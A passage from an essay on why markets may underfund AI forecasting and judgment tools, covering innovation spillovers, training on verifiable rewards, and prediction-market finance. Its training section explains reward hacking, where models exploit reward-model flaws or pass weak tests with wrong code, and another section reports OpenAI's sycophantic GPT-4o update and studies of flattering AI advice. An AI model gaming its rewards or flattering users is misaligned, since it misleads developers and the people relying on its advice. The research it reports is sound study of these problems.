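The coding agent's 20% may look high to an economist. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had kept only 2.2% of the surplus from innovation, which is its value to society minus the cost of producing it (reported in Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!*, 2004). His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) estimated innovators' profits for major industries and again concluded that they keep only a tiny fraction of what society gains.

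If nearly all innovation has spillovers, coding agents have them too. Spillovers alone would therefore justify supporting research in general, but not favoring forecasting tools over coding agents. The forum post *R&D is a Huge Externality* makes the usual argument for supporting research, which is that governments tax the whole economy, so they recover much more of the value of new technology than its inventors do.

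The two-product example shows how much depends on this. Suppose both makers collected 10% of the benefit. The coding agent would bring in $10 million and only break even, while the forecaster would bring in $50 million, and companies would compete to build it. Because the forecaster creates five times the benefit, the coding agent earns more only if its maker's share is more than five times as large. The second premise therefore needs a difference between the shares. It gets no support from a low average. (Nordhaus's 2.2% is not directly comparable with the shares in the example, because he measured what innovators keep after they have recovered their costs.)

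According to Cafe Hayek, Nordhaus suggested that innovators accept so little partly because they expect more, and NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) raises the possibility that investors in the internet boom made the same mistake. Hopeful investors might fund a policy forecaster that was bound to lose money. But they are at least as likely to be hopeful about coding agents, so their optimism could increase spending on both without correcting the imbalance.

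Tassey (2005) argues in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* that underinvestment can mean too little research or the wrong mix of it. The best evidence about the mix comes from Akcigit and colleagues' study of French companies from 2000 to 2006. Companies active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic research, as Nelson's account of Du Pont would suggest. From this pattern and other data, including patent citations, Akcigit and colleagues estimated that companies don't take into account 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others.

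In their model, an ideal economy would spend only slightly more on research in total, but it would move money from applied research, which gets too much, to basic research, which gets too little. Subsidizing both equally does little good because it encourages more applied research. The best subsidies in the model are 49% for basic research and 11% for applied. Spillovers can therefore differ enough between kinds of research to change what a funder should do. Nobody appears to have measured whether spillovers differ similarly between coding agents and AI forecasting tools.

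Without measurements, the argument has to depend on who uses the output. A forecast of a law's effects resembles basic research, because people in many fields can use it at once. But coding agents also create large benefits for people who don't pay for the agents. Companies that can write software cheaply will pass some of the saving on to their own customers, and programmers give a lot of code away. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI also limits what either can charge.

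Arrow's analysis suggests that a maker's share of the benefit may even fall as its product improves. An inventor who slightly reduces the cost of making something can charge a royalty equal to the whole saving, leaving the price to consumers unchanged. If the saving is very large, the inventor earns the most by letting the price fall and selling more, so consumers keep part of the benefit. A coding agent that made software far cheaper would fall into this second category.

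Nelson's point about broad companies also weakens the premise that commercial incentives underfund these tools. A company that sells AI to nearly every industry is in Du Pont's position, since better general judgment would improve most of its products. That gives it a commercial reason to pay for research on judgment, though not to run a free forecasting tool for the public.

The difference in spillovers probably depends more on the question a tool helps to answer than on the technology. If the question is about a law, an epidemic or a treaty, the buyer is a small part of the population that benefits, so the maker's share of the benefit is likely to be far lower than for code. There is no reason to expect any difference when a retailer forecasts its own sales. The second premise is therefore plausible for public policy and public deliberation, but weak for forecasting as a whole. The size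 of the difference is a guess, and the twentyfold gap in the example is only an illustration.

A funder who tried to support only the public questions would have to expect companies to relabel ordinary work to qualify. Akcigit and colleagues examined this problem for basic research and found that a targeted subsidy kept its advantage as long as companies mislabelled less than about half of the work. The funder's definition of a public question therefore wouldn't have to be perfect.

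### Forecasts that pay too well

Some forecasting may get too much funding. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that people can profit from foreknowledge that is worth nothing to society. Foreknowledge here means early news of something that time will reveal anyway, such as next year's weather, as opposed to the discovery of a fact that stays hidden until someone looks for it, such as the melting point of a new alloy.

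In his model, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if the year is good and 80 if it is bad, and people trade claims on each outcome. Suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. Only she knows that claims on the bad year are worthless, so she sells hers for 40 units of today's corn and uses that corn to buy claims on another 133 units in the good year. Her gain comes entirely from the people who traded with her. If everyone had heard the news at once, prices would have adjusted and each person would still have ended up with 200 units.

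The news becomes useful when people can act on it. Hirshleifer next lets each person invest one unit of today's corn to produce 2.5 more next year, but they must choose in advance whether the investment will produce corn in a good year or in a bad one. If the news is public, everyone chooses correctly and there is more corn. If it is secret, even the informed person invests for the bad year, as she would have without the news, because other people will pay her more for that corn than for corn in the good year.

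Differences of opinion can increase the waste. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage and produces $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will share the cost and hold the race.

AI makes this problem more relevant. A program that predicts a company's profits an hour before the announcement can make its owner rich, but few decisions outside the stock market depend on knowing them an hour early. Competing firms might still spend heavily to be first. Likewise, Preseen's founder reported winnings on Kalshi, which came from people on the other side of the bets. Such income is weak evidence that forecasting that helps the public is adequately funded.

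Hirshleifer's argument also suggests a way to pay for public knowledge. Someone who has traded on private information gains by publishing it, because prices then move in her favour. Eli Whitney spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, with little success, but he was the first to know that land suitable for cotton was about to become more valuable, and he could have bought some before others found out. A forecaster who foresaw the effects of a new law could similarly buy the shares that would benefit and then publish the analysis.

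Hirshleifer saw several limits to profiting from a forecast by trading on it. The forecaster may have little money to trade with. Unrelated events can move the price the other way. Backers are hard to find, because anyone can claim to know the future. The method also requires an asset whose price depends on the answer, and a town's debate about a tram line or a manager's moral dilemma usually has no such asset. Hirshleifer concluded that private rewards for invention might be too large or too small, and that theory alone couldn't settle which.

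Publishing a forecast too early can also do harm. People who dislike risk insure each other against a bad outcome, and they can't do so once everyone knows who will suffer it. If a perfect forecast named the towns that would flood next year, nobody would sell those towns flood insurance. In Hirshleifer's trading model, people would pay to keep such news secret until they had finished trading. In practice, the towns could build defences or move, and the benefit of doing so might easily be larger than the loss of insurance.

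### Benefits that arrive slowly

A product may also be hard to charge for because its benefits take years to appear, as the effects of a treaty or a long-range plan do. Budish and colleagues tested whether companies neglect research with delayed benefits. They chose cancer because a company usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so trials generally take longer when patients already survive for many years. A private company funded a 3-year trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial of one for early-stage prostate cancer.

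Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, mostly sorted by type and stage of cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread through the body, which had a survival rate of about 10%, compared with just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which had a rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

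Early cancers might be harder to treat, so the pattern alone doesn't show that delay caused it. But for leukaemia and similar cancers, regulators accept blood-cell counts as early evidence that a drug works, so trials are short however long patients live. Research on these cancers didn't decline as survival rose, and they had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate.

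Any sensible funder would prefer quick results to slow ones, all else being equal, so Budish and colleagues also compared private trials with public ones. Research declined more steeply in the private trials as patients' expected survival rose, which suggests that companies are more impatient than society should want them to be. However, the records named a sponsor for only about half of the trials. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

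Companies may underinvest in drugs that need long trials for two reasons, and it's unclear how much each contributes. Patents run from the date of invention, so a long trial uses up years in which a company can charge high prices. Managers may also care too much about quick returns. AI tools don't face compulsory decade-long trials, so only the second reason clearly applies to them. But AI products have short commercial lives, as Anthropic's sales show, so a planning tool that needed five years to prove its worth would be obsolete before its maker could show customers that it worked.

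The cancer study suggests that early measures of success could attract private money. A long-range forecaster might be judged by its accuracy on questions that resolve within months, and a deliberation tool by whether people on both sides endorse the outcome. Such measures help only if they track the result people care about. Budish and colleagues give the example of PSA, a protein whose blood level rises with the extent of prostate cancer. A drug that lowers PSA may not help anyone live longer, and a deliberation tool could likewise leave everyone satisfied with a bad decision.

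## Why training favors tasks whose results can be checked

A technology can advance slowly because few people buy it or because it is hard to improve. In Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research, the two causes have the same effect. Multiplying its equation for yearly research spending, *z*, by the yield of new products per dollar, *δ*, gives the number of new products a year:

*δz* = *δmS* − *r*.

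Sales (*S*) and ease of improvement (*δ*) affect progress only through their product, so halving one slows progress as much as halving the other. If AI improves more slowly at policy analysis than at coding, the reason could be a small market, a lack of good ways to train for it, or both. A funder needs to know which, because a promise to buy policy analysis won't help much if nobody knows how to train AI to do it better.

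### How a checkable answer trains a model

For language models, ease of improvement depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answers. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a computer can calculate cheaply and reliably. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of training with such rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. Each question went through four steps:

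1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question with a known solution. They differed because a language model picks its words partly at random.
2. A simple program scored each answer. In mathematics, it compared the final result with the correct one. In coding, it ran the answer against a set of tests.
3. The software subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores varied.
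4. It then changed the model slightly, so that answers with above-average scores became more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

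DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of training, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. Grading them by hand at five minutes each would have taken more than 200 years of full-time work. The model saw no examples of good reasoning during this training, but its accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to write longer answers and recheck its own steps.

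No simple program can check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so developers usually collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments and score new answers. DeepSeek trained one for general requests, using 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had judged. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in its final stage of training, because with more rounds the model being trained risked learning to exploit flaws in the reward model, earning high scores without giving better answers. This problem, known as reward hacking, limits how long developers can usefully train on tasks without a reliable check.

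Verifiable rewards have flaws too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model may write incorrect code that passes weak tests. Even a reliable check usually covers only a narrow part of quality, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. For example, a program can pass every test and still be very hard for other engineers to read.

### The signal for each task

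The table gives a rough comparison of the signals that developers could use for six kinds of task.

| Task | Possible signal | Speed | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether tests pass | Seconds to minutes | Very low once someone has written the tests | High, if the tests are thorough |
| Mathematics | Whether the result is correct, or a proof checker accepts the proof | Seconds to minutes | Low, though someone must state the problem precisely | Almost perfect for formal proofs |
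| Forecasts up to a year ahead | What happened | Days to months | Low if AI writes and resolves the questions | Good over hundreds of questions, poor for one |
| Forecasts more than a year ahead | What happened, or experts' opinion in the meantime | Years, or hours for an opinion | Low for the outcome, high for experts | Good for outcomes that arrive too late, uncertain for opinions |
| Group deliberation | Whether participants agree or feel satisfied | Hours to weeks | High, because it takes real groups | Low, because a group can agree on a bad decision |
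| Moral reasoning | Raters' approval, or consistency between answers | Minutes | Moderate | Low and disputed |

Even short-range forecasts give a much noisier training signal than code. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Being fairly sure which forecaster was better would take more than 300 such questions. Training can average out this noise, but only if the questions are largely independent. A thousand questions about the same election provide far less information than a thousand about unrelated events.

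More data wouldn't solve this problem for deliberation, because a town that chooses one tram route never learns how the other would have worked. Developers therefore have to train the tool on residents' agreement or satisfaction instead of on results. They could cut the cost by simulating the residents with AI programs, but they would then be training the tool to produce simulated agreement or satisfaction.

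### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics helps show whether revenue or checkability matters more, because computers can check proofs but few customers will pay for them. Code can't separate the two, since it is both lucrative and easy to check. AI systems solved many famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, whereas they would have been mediocre at it if sales determined everything. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes how an OpenAI system's new results impressed and frightened mathematicians in August. The results came with proofs that others could check independently.

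This is good evidence that direct revenue isn't the only cause. But training on mathematics may bring in revenue indirectly, by making models better at other work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 competition problems, almost none of which involved programming. Its score on a standard coding test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. An AI company that wanted only to sell coding agents could therefore have good reason to train on mathematics.

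Publicity is a plausible motive for companies to set AI models to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. However, a company can win prestige this way only because other people can confirm the result. If it announced that its model had settled whether people may eat animals, it would get attention, but no proof checker could resolve the dispute. Research value is another plausible motive, since an AI that can find a long, original proof may also be useful for designing better AI. Without figures for how companies divide their computing power, outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributes.

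Besides being easy to check, mathematics problems are usually self-contained, so a model can work on them without interviewing anyone or finding out what a government privately intends. Some of the progress in mathematics may come from this. Yin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the reward by training on the same mathematics problems with two different signals. Training with a program that checked the answers raised accuracy on a set of 500 problems by 8.2 percentage points, and training with a reward model that never saw the correct answers raised it by 7.2.

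A strict check hardly mattered in Yin and colleagues' runs, but each run involved only about 61,000 graded answers, barely 1% of DeepSeek's number, so there was much less opportunity for reward hacking. The results suggest that developers can get early gains from an approximate signal, but that very long training needs a signal the model can't easily exploit.

### The gap on open-ended work

If training favors tasks whose results can be checked, AI should be weakest where nobody can check its work automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research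 and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern found by the evaluation organization METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to what a moral reasoning aid would have to do. These results establish a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, but showing that it is growing would require running the same open-ended tests on several generations of models.

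Philosophical arguments don't help separate the effect of checkability from that of revenue, since nobody makes much money from scoring them. Office work is a better comparison. In *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, Parekh (2026) argues that the market for AI in other office work is far larger than the market for coding, but that this work has nothing like a compiler, which rejects faulty code. If potential sales were all that mattered, office work would be ahead of coding, but Anthropic's enterprise accounts suggest that it still brings in little revenue per worker.

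Parekh's point is mainly about customers, who can't measure what they are buying. A moral coach is a credence good, and its developer has the same trouble as its customers in telling whether it works. Poor feedback therefore reduces both what people will pay and how fast the product improves. Because a good test would increase both revenue and checkability, their effects can't be fully separated.

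In Yin and colleagues' experiment, skills learned on checkable tasks carried over only partly to conversation. Training on mathematics with an automatic check raised the small model's win rate on a conversation test from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%.

The conversation test also has a weakness. It relied on an AI judge's preference between answers, so it measured how appealing they were, and an appealing forecast or piece of moral advice may be wrong.

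### When approval stands in for truth

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

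OpenAI relied on users' approval again when it decided whether to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and block a release over such problems even when users' ratings look good.

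Milder flattery was common beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of them, but the models on average said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time.

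Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering AI response or one that agreed with the human majority. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 800 |
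| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Each percentage compares the flattering AI with the balanced one. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The version Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* included three experiments with 2,405 participants and reached the same conclusions. The experiments measured people's intentions right after the advice, so they don't show how many apologies the flattery prevented. But they do show why ratings make a poor training signal for this kind of advice, since participants gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to repair a relationship.

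*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through repeated conversations about personal dilemmas. Given a choice, most picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. By the end, participants were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family.

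The most important contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings, including moral ones. On average, AI advice moved people away from what they already favored, though most of the experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. The AI flattered people and offered extra arguments for their side, but it also told them things they hadn't considered, and this information generally had the larger effect.

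The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with balanced advice, while the later experiment tested whether advice moved people away from their starting view. Flattering advice could be better than no advice and still worse than balanced advice. In the later experiment, more sycophancy weakened the helpful effect.

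Their findings differ on what users want, since participants in the later experiment did not prefer more sycophancy. If that holds generally, companies have less commercial reason to flatter users than Cheng and colleagues fear. Preferences may also depend on the subject. Someone who has just argued with a sister probably wants reassurance more than someone deciding how to divide a sum of money does.

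Moral advice can be tested in at least one way without agreeing on the right answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) presented an AI with 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side's perspective. The AI told both sides that they were not at fault in 41% of the conflicts when set to be mildly sycophantic, and in 63% when set to be strongly sycophantic. A computer can easily count such contradictions, so they could serve as a partial verifiable reward. The check wouldn't teach good judgment by itself, because an AI that told everyone they were at fault would also pass.

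The same work tested the AI on factual questions, including whether it abandoned correct answers. An AI set to be objective ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% at its ordinary setting and 8.7% when strongly sycophantic. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how developers set an assistant to behave, which they could improve without waiting for a more capable model.

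### Errors that do not hurt sales

Whether companies fix an AI tool's faults depends partly on who notices them. Coefficient Giving predicted that companies would leave subtler faults alone because their incentives favor tasks that are easy to measure and clearly worth money. A company will try to stop its research assistant from inventing academic papers or court cases, because those errors lose it customers. It may not lose any if the assistant is slightly too confident or gives a little too much weight to the user's opinion.

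The events of 2025 fit this prediction fairly well. OpenAI withdrew the blatantly flattering update within days, while Cheng and colleagues found milder flattery in models from several companies months later. But a bias is subtle mainly because nobody has measured it, and once someone publishes a score for each model, customers can compare them. Coefficient Giving hoped that public tests would lead companies to compete to improve their models.

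But a public score is only as good as the standard behind it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this the problem of ground truth, meaning a way to know which answers are good. It argues that the main obstacle to epistemic tools was the quality of AI models until recently, and is now a lack of people working on them. As AI takes over research and software development, that labor will get cheap, and ground truth will become one of the scarce inputs.

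Forethought thinks people can still build useful tools today, because most tools can rely on the generally sensible judgment of existing models. Making them excellent is harder. Human experts can supply judgments to train on, but their time will look increasingly expensive as everything else is automated. AI judges are cheaper, but small errors in one system may grow when it helps train the next.

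The problem is worst in conceptual work, such as philosophy. People are poor at judging whether a clarification is real or just feels satisfying, so training on their reactions could produce a very persuasive AI that is often wrong. More money or computing power would then make the tool more dangerous, since it would become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Forethought suggests starting now on the work that takes human time, such as collecting examples of wise decisions or recording how researchers argue with each other. Companies have little commercial reason to do this before they have a product to sell.

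### Forecasts that computers can score

Forecasting is the exception among these tasks, because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. Finnveden describes how AI could produce training data in bulk. One program would write questions about what tomorrow's newspaper will report, a second would predict the answers, and a third would read the newspaper and score the predictions. Developers wouldn't have to pay a human expert for each question, and they could produce more data by using more computing power. Forethought accordingly expects that automated research can improve forecasting tools without serious difficulty in establishing the correct answers, and thinks people are probably already willing to invest in these tools.

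This reply is strong for events in the near future, so checkability gives funders little reason to treat short-range forecasting as neglected. The reply is weaker for more distant events. For events between one month and a year away, Finnveden expects too little data to train a model's instincts directly, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning tend to work (for example, whether analogies with past events help or mislead) and to teach models to use the better ones. Beyond a year, developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what they had learned from the shorter forecasts.

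Developers could avoid the wait by testing models on past events. If a model had seen nothing written after 2015, they could ask it about 2025 and score its ten-year forecasts at once. But later information is hard to keep out. Websites update old articles, so a page dated 2015 may contain hints about what happened afterward. Finnveden cites a forecasting project by Danny Halawi and colleagues that avoided this problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which meant giving up most of the web. Developers could also train a model on its data in chronological order and save copies along the way. A company would have to commit to this before starting an expensive training run, without knowing whether it would make the model worse.

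Automatic scoring also favors questions that resolve clearly, but decisions often depend on other questions. Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts of what would happen under a particular choice, such as emissions under a certain carbon tax. If a government considers five tax rates and an AI forecasts emissions under each, only one of the forecasts can be scored, because the government can adopt only one rate. Even that score doesn't show how much the tax changed emissions, because nobody can observe the same country in the same year without it. An AI could therefore have an excellent record of predicting news events and still give poor advice about which tax to choose.

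## Where buyers do pay for forecasts and analysis

Forecasting is easier to train and sell than most kinds of judgment. Since 2025, investors have put billions of dollars into companies that trade, produce or use forecasts, which is the best evidence against the claim that the market neglects forecasting.

### The betting exchanges

The largest of these companies run prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. AI forecasters trade on these markets, and anyone can read the prices as forecasts, although the markets aren't AI tools themselves.

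Kalshi, which is federally regulated in the United States, raised $185 million in June 2025 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Hits $2 Billion Valuation in Paradigm-Led Deal* (2025). Its lawyers at Cooley list three more rounds in *Kalshi Raises $1 Billion Series F* (2026): $300 million in October 2025, $1 billion in December 2025 and $1 billion in May 2026. HedgeCo.Net's *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports another $1 billion in October 2026. These rounds total about $3.5 billion in 16 months, or 350 times the maximum Coefficient Giving planned to award through its call for proposals.

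Its main rival, Polymarket, had raised about $279 million by October 2025. That month Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to invest $2 billion, according to The Block's *Polymarket discloses past funding rounds totaling $205 million* (2025). Intercontinental Exchange (2026) reports paying $1 billion of that in October and $600 million the following March. In September 2026 Polymarket was raising a further $1 billion at a valuation of $21 billion, according to Dina's *Trump Jr's fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round* (2026).

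Trading has grown even faster than investment, though the usual figures exaggerate its size because they count every contract at its potential $1 payout, whatever the buyer paid. By that measure, traders exchanged $123.6 billion in October 2026. They spent $22.7 billion, or about 18 cents per contract, but even that total is more than they spent in all of 2025. The exchanges collected $647 million in fees. The October figures appear in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) and come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Kalshi.

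Most of this money is on sports. From July 2024 to April 2026, sports made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Cryptocurrency made up 7% of Kalshi's volume and 20% of Polymarket's, and politics made up 4% of Kalshi's and a third of Polymarket's. InGame applied Kalshi's fee formula to the exchange's 2025 trades and estimated that sports accounted for $234.6 million of $263.5 million in fees. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that nearly half of Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was in parlays, which are bets that several things will all happen.

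Elections fell from 77% of Polymarket's volume in the last month of the 2024 campaign to 3.4% in the same month of 2026, according to TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026). Some of this drop is because 2026 had no presidential race. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) found $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms, less than people had already traded on the 2028 elections.

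Kalshi's founders describe the dominance of sports as a phase, according to a16z, and other categories have grown quickly. Kalshi says its markets outside sports bring in more than $1 billion a year at their current rate, according to Dong Jing's *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资* (2026). InGame's estimate for 2025 was under $30 million. But the markets outside sports include a lot of gambling. ON360's *Kalshi Trade Data Show Sports Bets Dwarf the Contracts It Calls Swaps* (2026) describes an analysis of Kalshi's August trades, which found that sports and short-dated bets on cryptocurrencies and commodities made up about 95% of volume. Contracts on interest rates, inflation and stock indices made up 0.6%.

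If August was typical, the remaining 5% of Kalshi's third-quarter volume still came to roughly $7 billion. Football betting on the same exchange doesn't make the other prices less accurate, and its fees help pay for the exchange. The exchange charges people who want to bet and publishes the forecasts for free, which partly solves the problem of charging for public information. Many people look at these forecasts. Polymarket's website had 38 million visits in October, as many as Bloomberg's.

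### Questions that bettors avoid

Bettors choose which questions to bet on, and they have good financial reasons to avoid many of those that a government or charity would most like answered.

Time is one of them. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a careful analyst knows that the true chance is 60%. She can expect a 20% profit. If the contract is on tonight's game, she can have the money back tomorrow and look for another mistake. If it is on an event ten years away, the same profit amounts to about 1.8% a year, probably less than she would earn on a government bond. The mistake will stay in the price because correcting it isn't worth her while. An exchange that paid interest on her stake would reduce this problem, but it would have its own reason to prefer the game. SGI Europe gives Kalshi's general fee as

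0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*),

where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price in dollars. Someone who puts $100 into 50-cent contracts gets 200 of them and pays a fee of $3.50. A customer who does this every week brings in $182 a year. One who buys a ten-year contract and holds it brings in $3.50 in a decade.

Market prices for rare catastrophes are unreliable even over short periods. If a severe pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting this year, and a contract that pays $1 if one starts costs 1 cent, the price implies a risk ten times too high. To correct it, somebody has to put up 99 cents for a year to win 1 cent, for an expected profit of 0.9 cents before fees. Someone who thinks the price understates the risk might never collect, because a large enough catastrophe could leave no exchange to pay the winnings.

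Bets on conditional questions, such as what emissions would be under a carbon tax, tie up money for an even smaller expected profit. Markets usually return everyone's stake if the government doesn't adopt the tax, so a 10% chance of adoption cuts the analyst's expected profit from 20% to 2%. The price can also mislead. Governments may be more likely to tax carbon when emissions are already falling, so a forecast of low emissions under the tax would partly reflect that existing decline rather than the tax's effect.

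Exchanges don't pay for explanations either. A trader who publishes her reasons before she has finished buying helps her competitors. Hirshleifer's argument implies that she gains by publishing afterward, but her readers know that she then has an interest in persuading them. A minister who sees a price of 20% can't tell which assumptions it depends on or whether new information in the ministry's files should change it.

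This may be part of why good prediction market prices have had so little effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* revisits its writer's earlier prediction that large markets on important world events would revolutionize society. Such markets now exist, but he reports that he doesn't "feel revolutionized". He doesn't blame the quality of the prices, and even argues that insider trading, though bad for other traders, should make them more accurate.

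### Forecasts made to order

A customer who pays a forecaster directly avoids most of these limits. The question about colds in 2040 would have made a poor contract, but FutureSearch answered it and explained its reasoning. A customer can also ask for forecasts under five different tax rates, or supply confidential documents for the program to read. FutureSearch, Preseen and the London company Mantic, whose program came eighth in Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, compete in this business.

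The market can supply long-range and conditional forecasts with reasons, but it lacks a customer who will pay for them on the public's behalf. A property company that bought a forecast of a housing law's effects, for example, would have no reason to share it with tenants.

Trading firms are more natural customers because they can turn a small improvement in accuracy into money without persuading anyone. AIA Forecaster, the system with a supervisor agent described earlier, came from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. That improvement is valuable to a trader, but less so to a newspaper, which could print the market price for free. Bridgewater published its method, but a firm that trades on its forecasts has little reason to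 publish them, so the public learns of them only through changes in the price.

Some companies want protection against an event more than a forecast of it. An importer might buy a contract that pays out if a tariff rises, as a form of insurance. In May 2026, Kalshi announced that trading by institutions had increased by 800% in six months and said that they increasingly used its contracts this way. By September it was working with 500 institutions, which made up a quarter of its trading volume, excluding market makers (firms that stand ready to buy or sell at any time). This is one of the more hopeful signs for public forecasting, because trading by companies like the importer would create a public price for a policy question. But the August figures suggest that such contracts are still a very small part of the business, and the institutions include funds that trade on sports.

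Some companies sell AI tools that analyze existing research. Elicit, which finds scientific papers and extracts their results into tables, announced in February 2025 that it had raised $22 million. It began inside Ought, a nonprofit research group, and became a separate company in 2023, so charitable money paid for the early work before investors did. Its likely customers are researchers and their employers, especially drug companies, which have to review large numbers of studies. Their willingness to pay is little evidence that anybody would buy an analysis of a treaty, for which there is no comparable set of studies to review.

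Companies that simulate people address questions closer to strategic ones. Aaru uses large numbers of AI agents to simulate customers or voters, and TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that investors had valued it at $1 billion for part of a funding round. Simile, a rival, raised $100 million in February 2026. It grew out of Stanford research in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI model of every participant. The models matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

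A town council could use such a simulation to see how residents might react to a tram route. The usual customer, though, is a company testing whether shoppers will like a product, or a campaign testing which message will win votes. The campaign's use of it might leave voters no better informed, and possibly worse informed. Survey answers are also much easier to check than reactions to a proposal nobody has made yet, so the 85% figure may not apply to the questions that would matter most.

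| Product | Who pays | Typical questions | Whether the public sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Traders, through fees | Games, cryptocurrency prices, elections | Prices, but seldom reasons |
| Forecast made to order | Businesses, investors, individuals | Whatever the customer asks | Only if the customer shares it |
| Trading firm's own forecaster | The firm | Anything that moves a price | Indirectly, through prices |
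| Research assistant | Researchers and their employers | What existing studies found | Sometimes, in a later publication |
| Simulated customers or voters | Brands, consultants, campaigns | How people will react to a product or message | Seldom |

### Prediction markets inside companies

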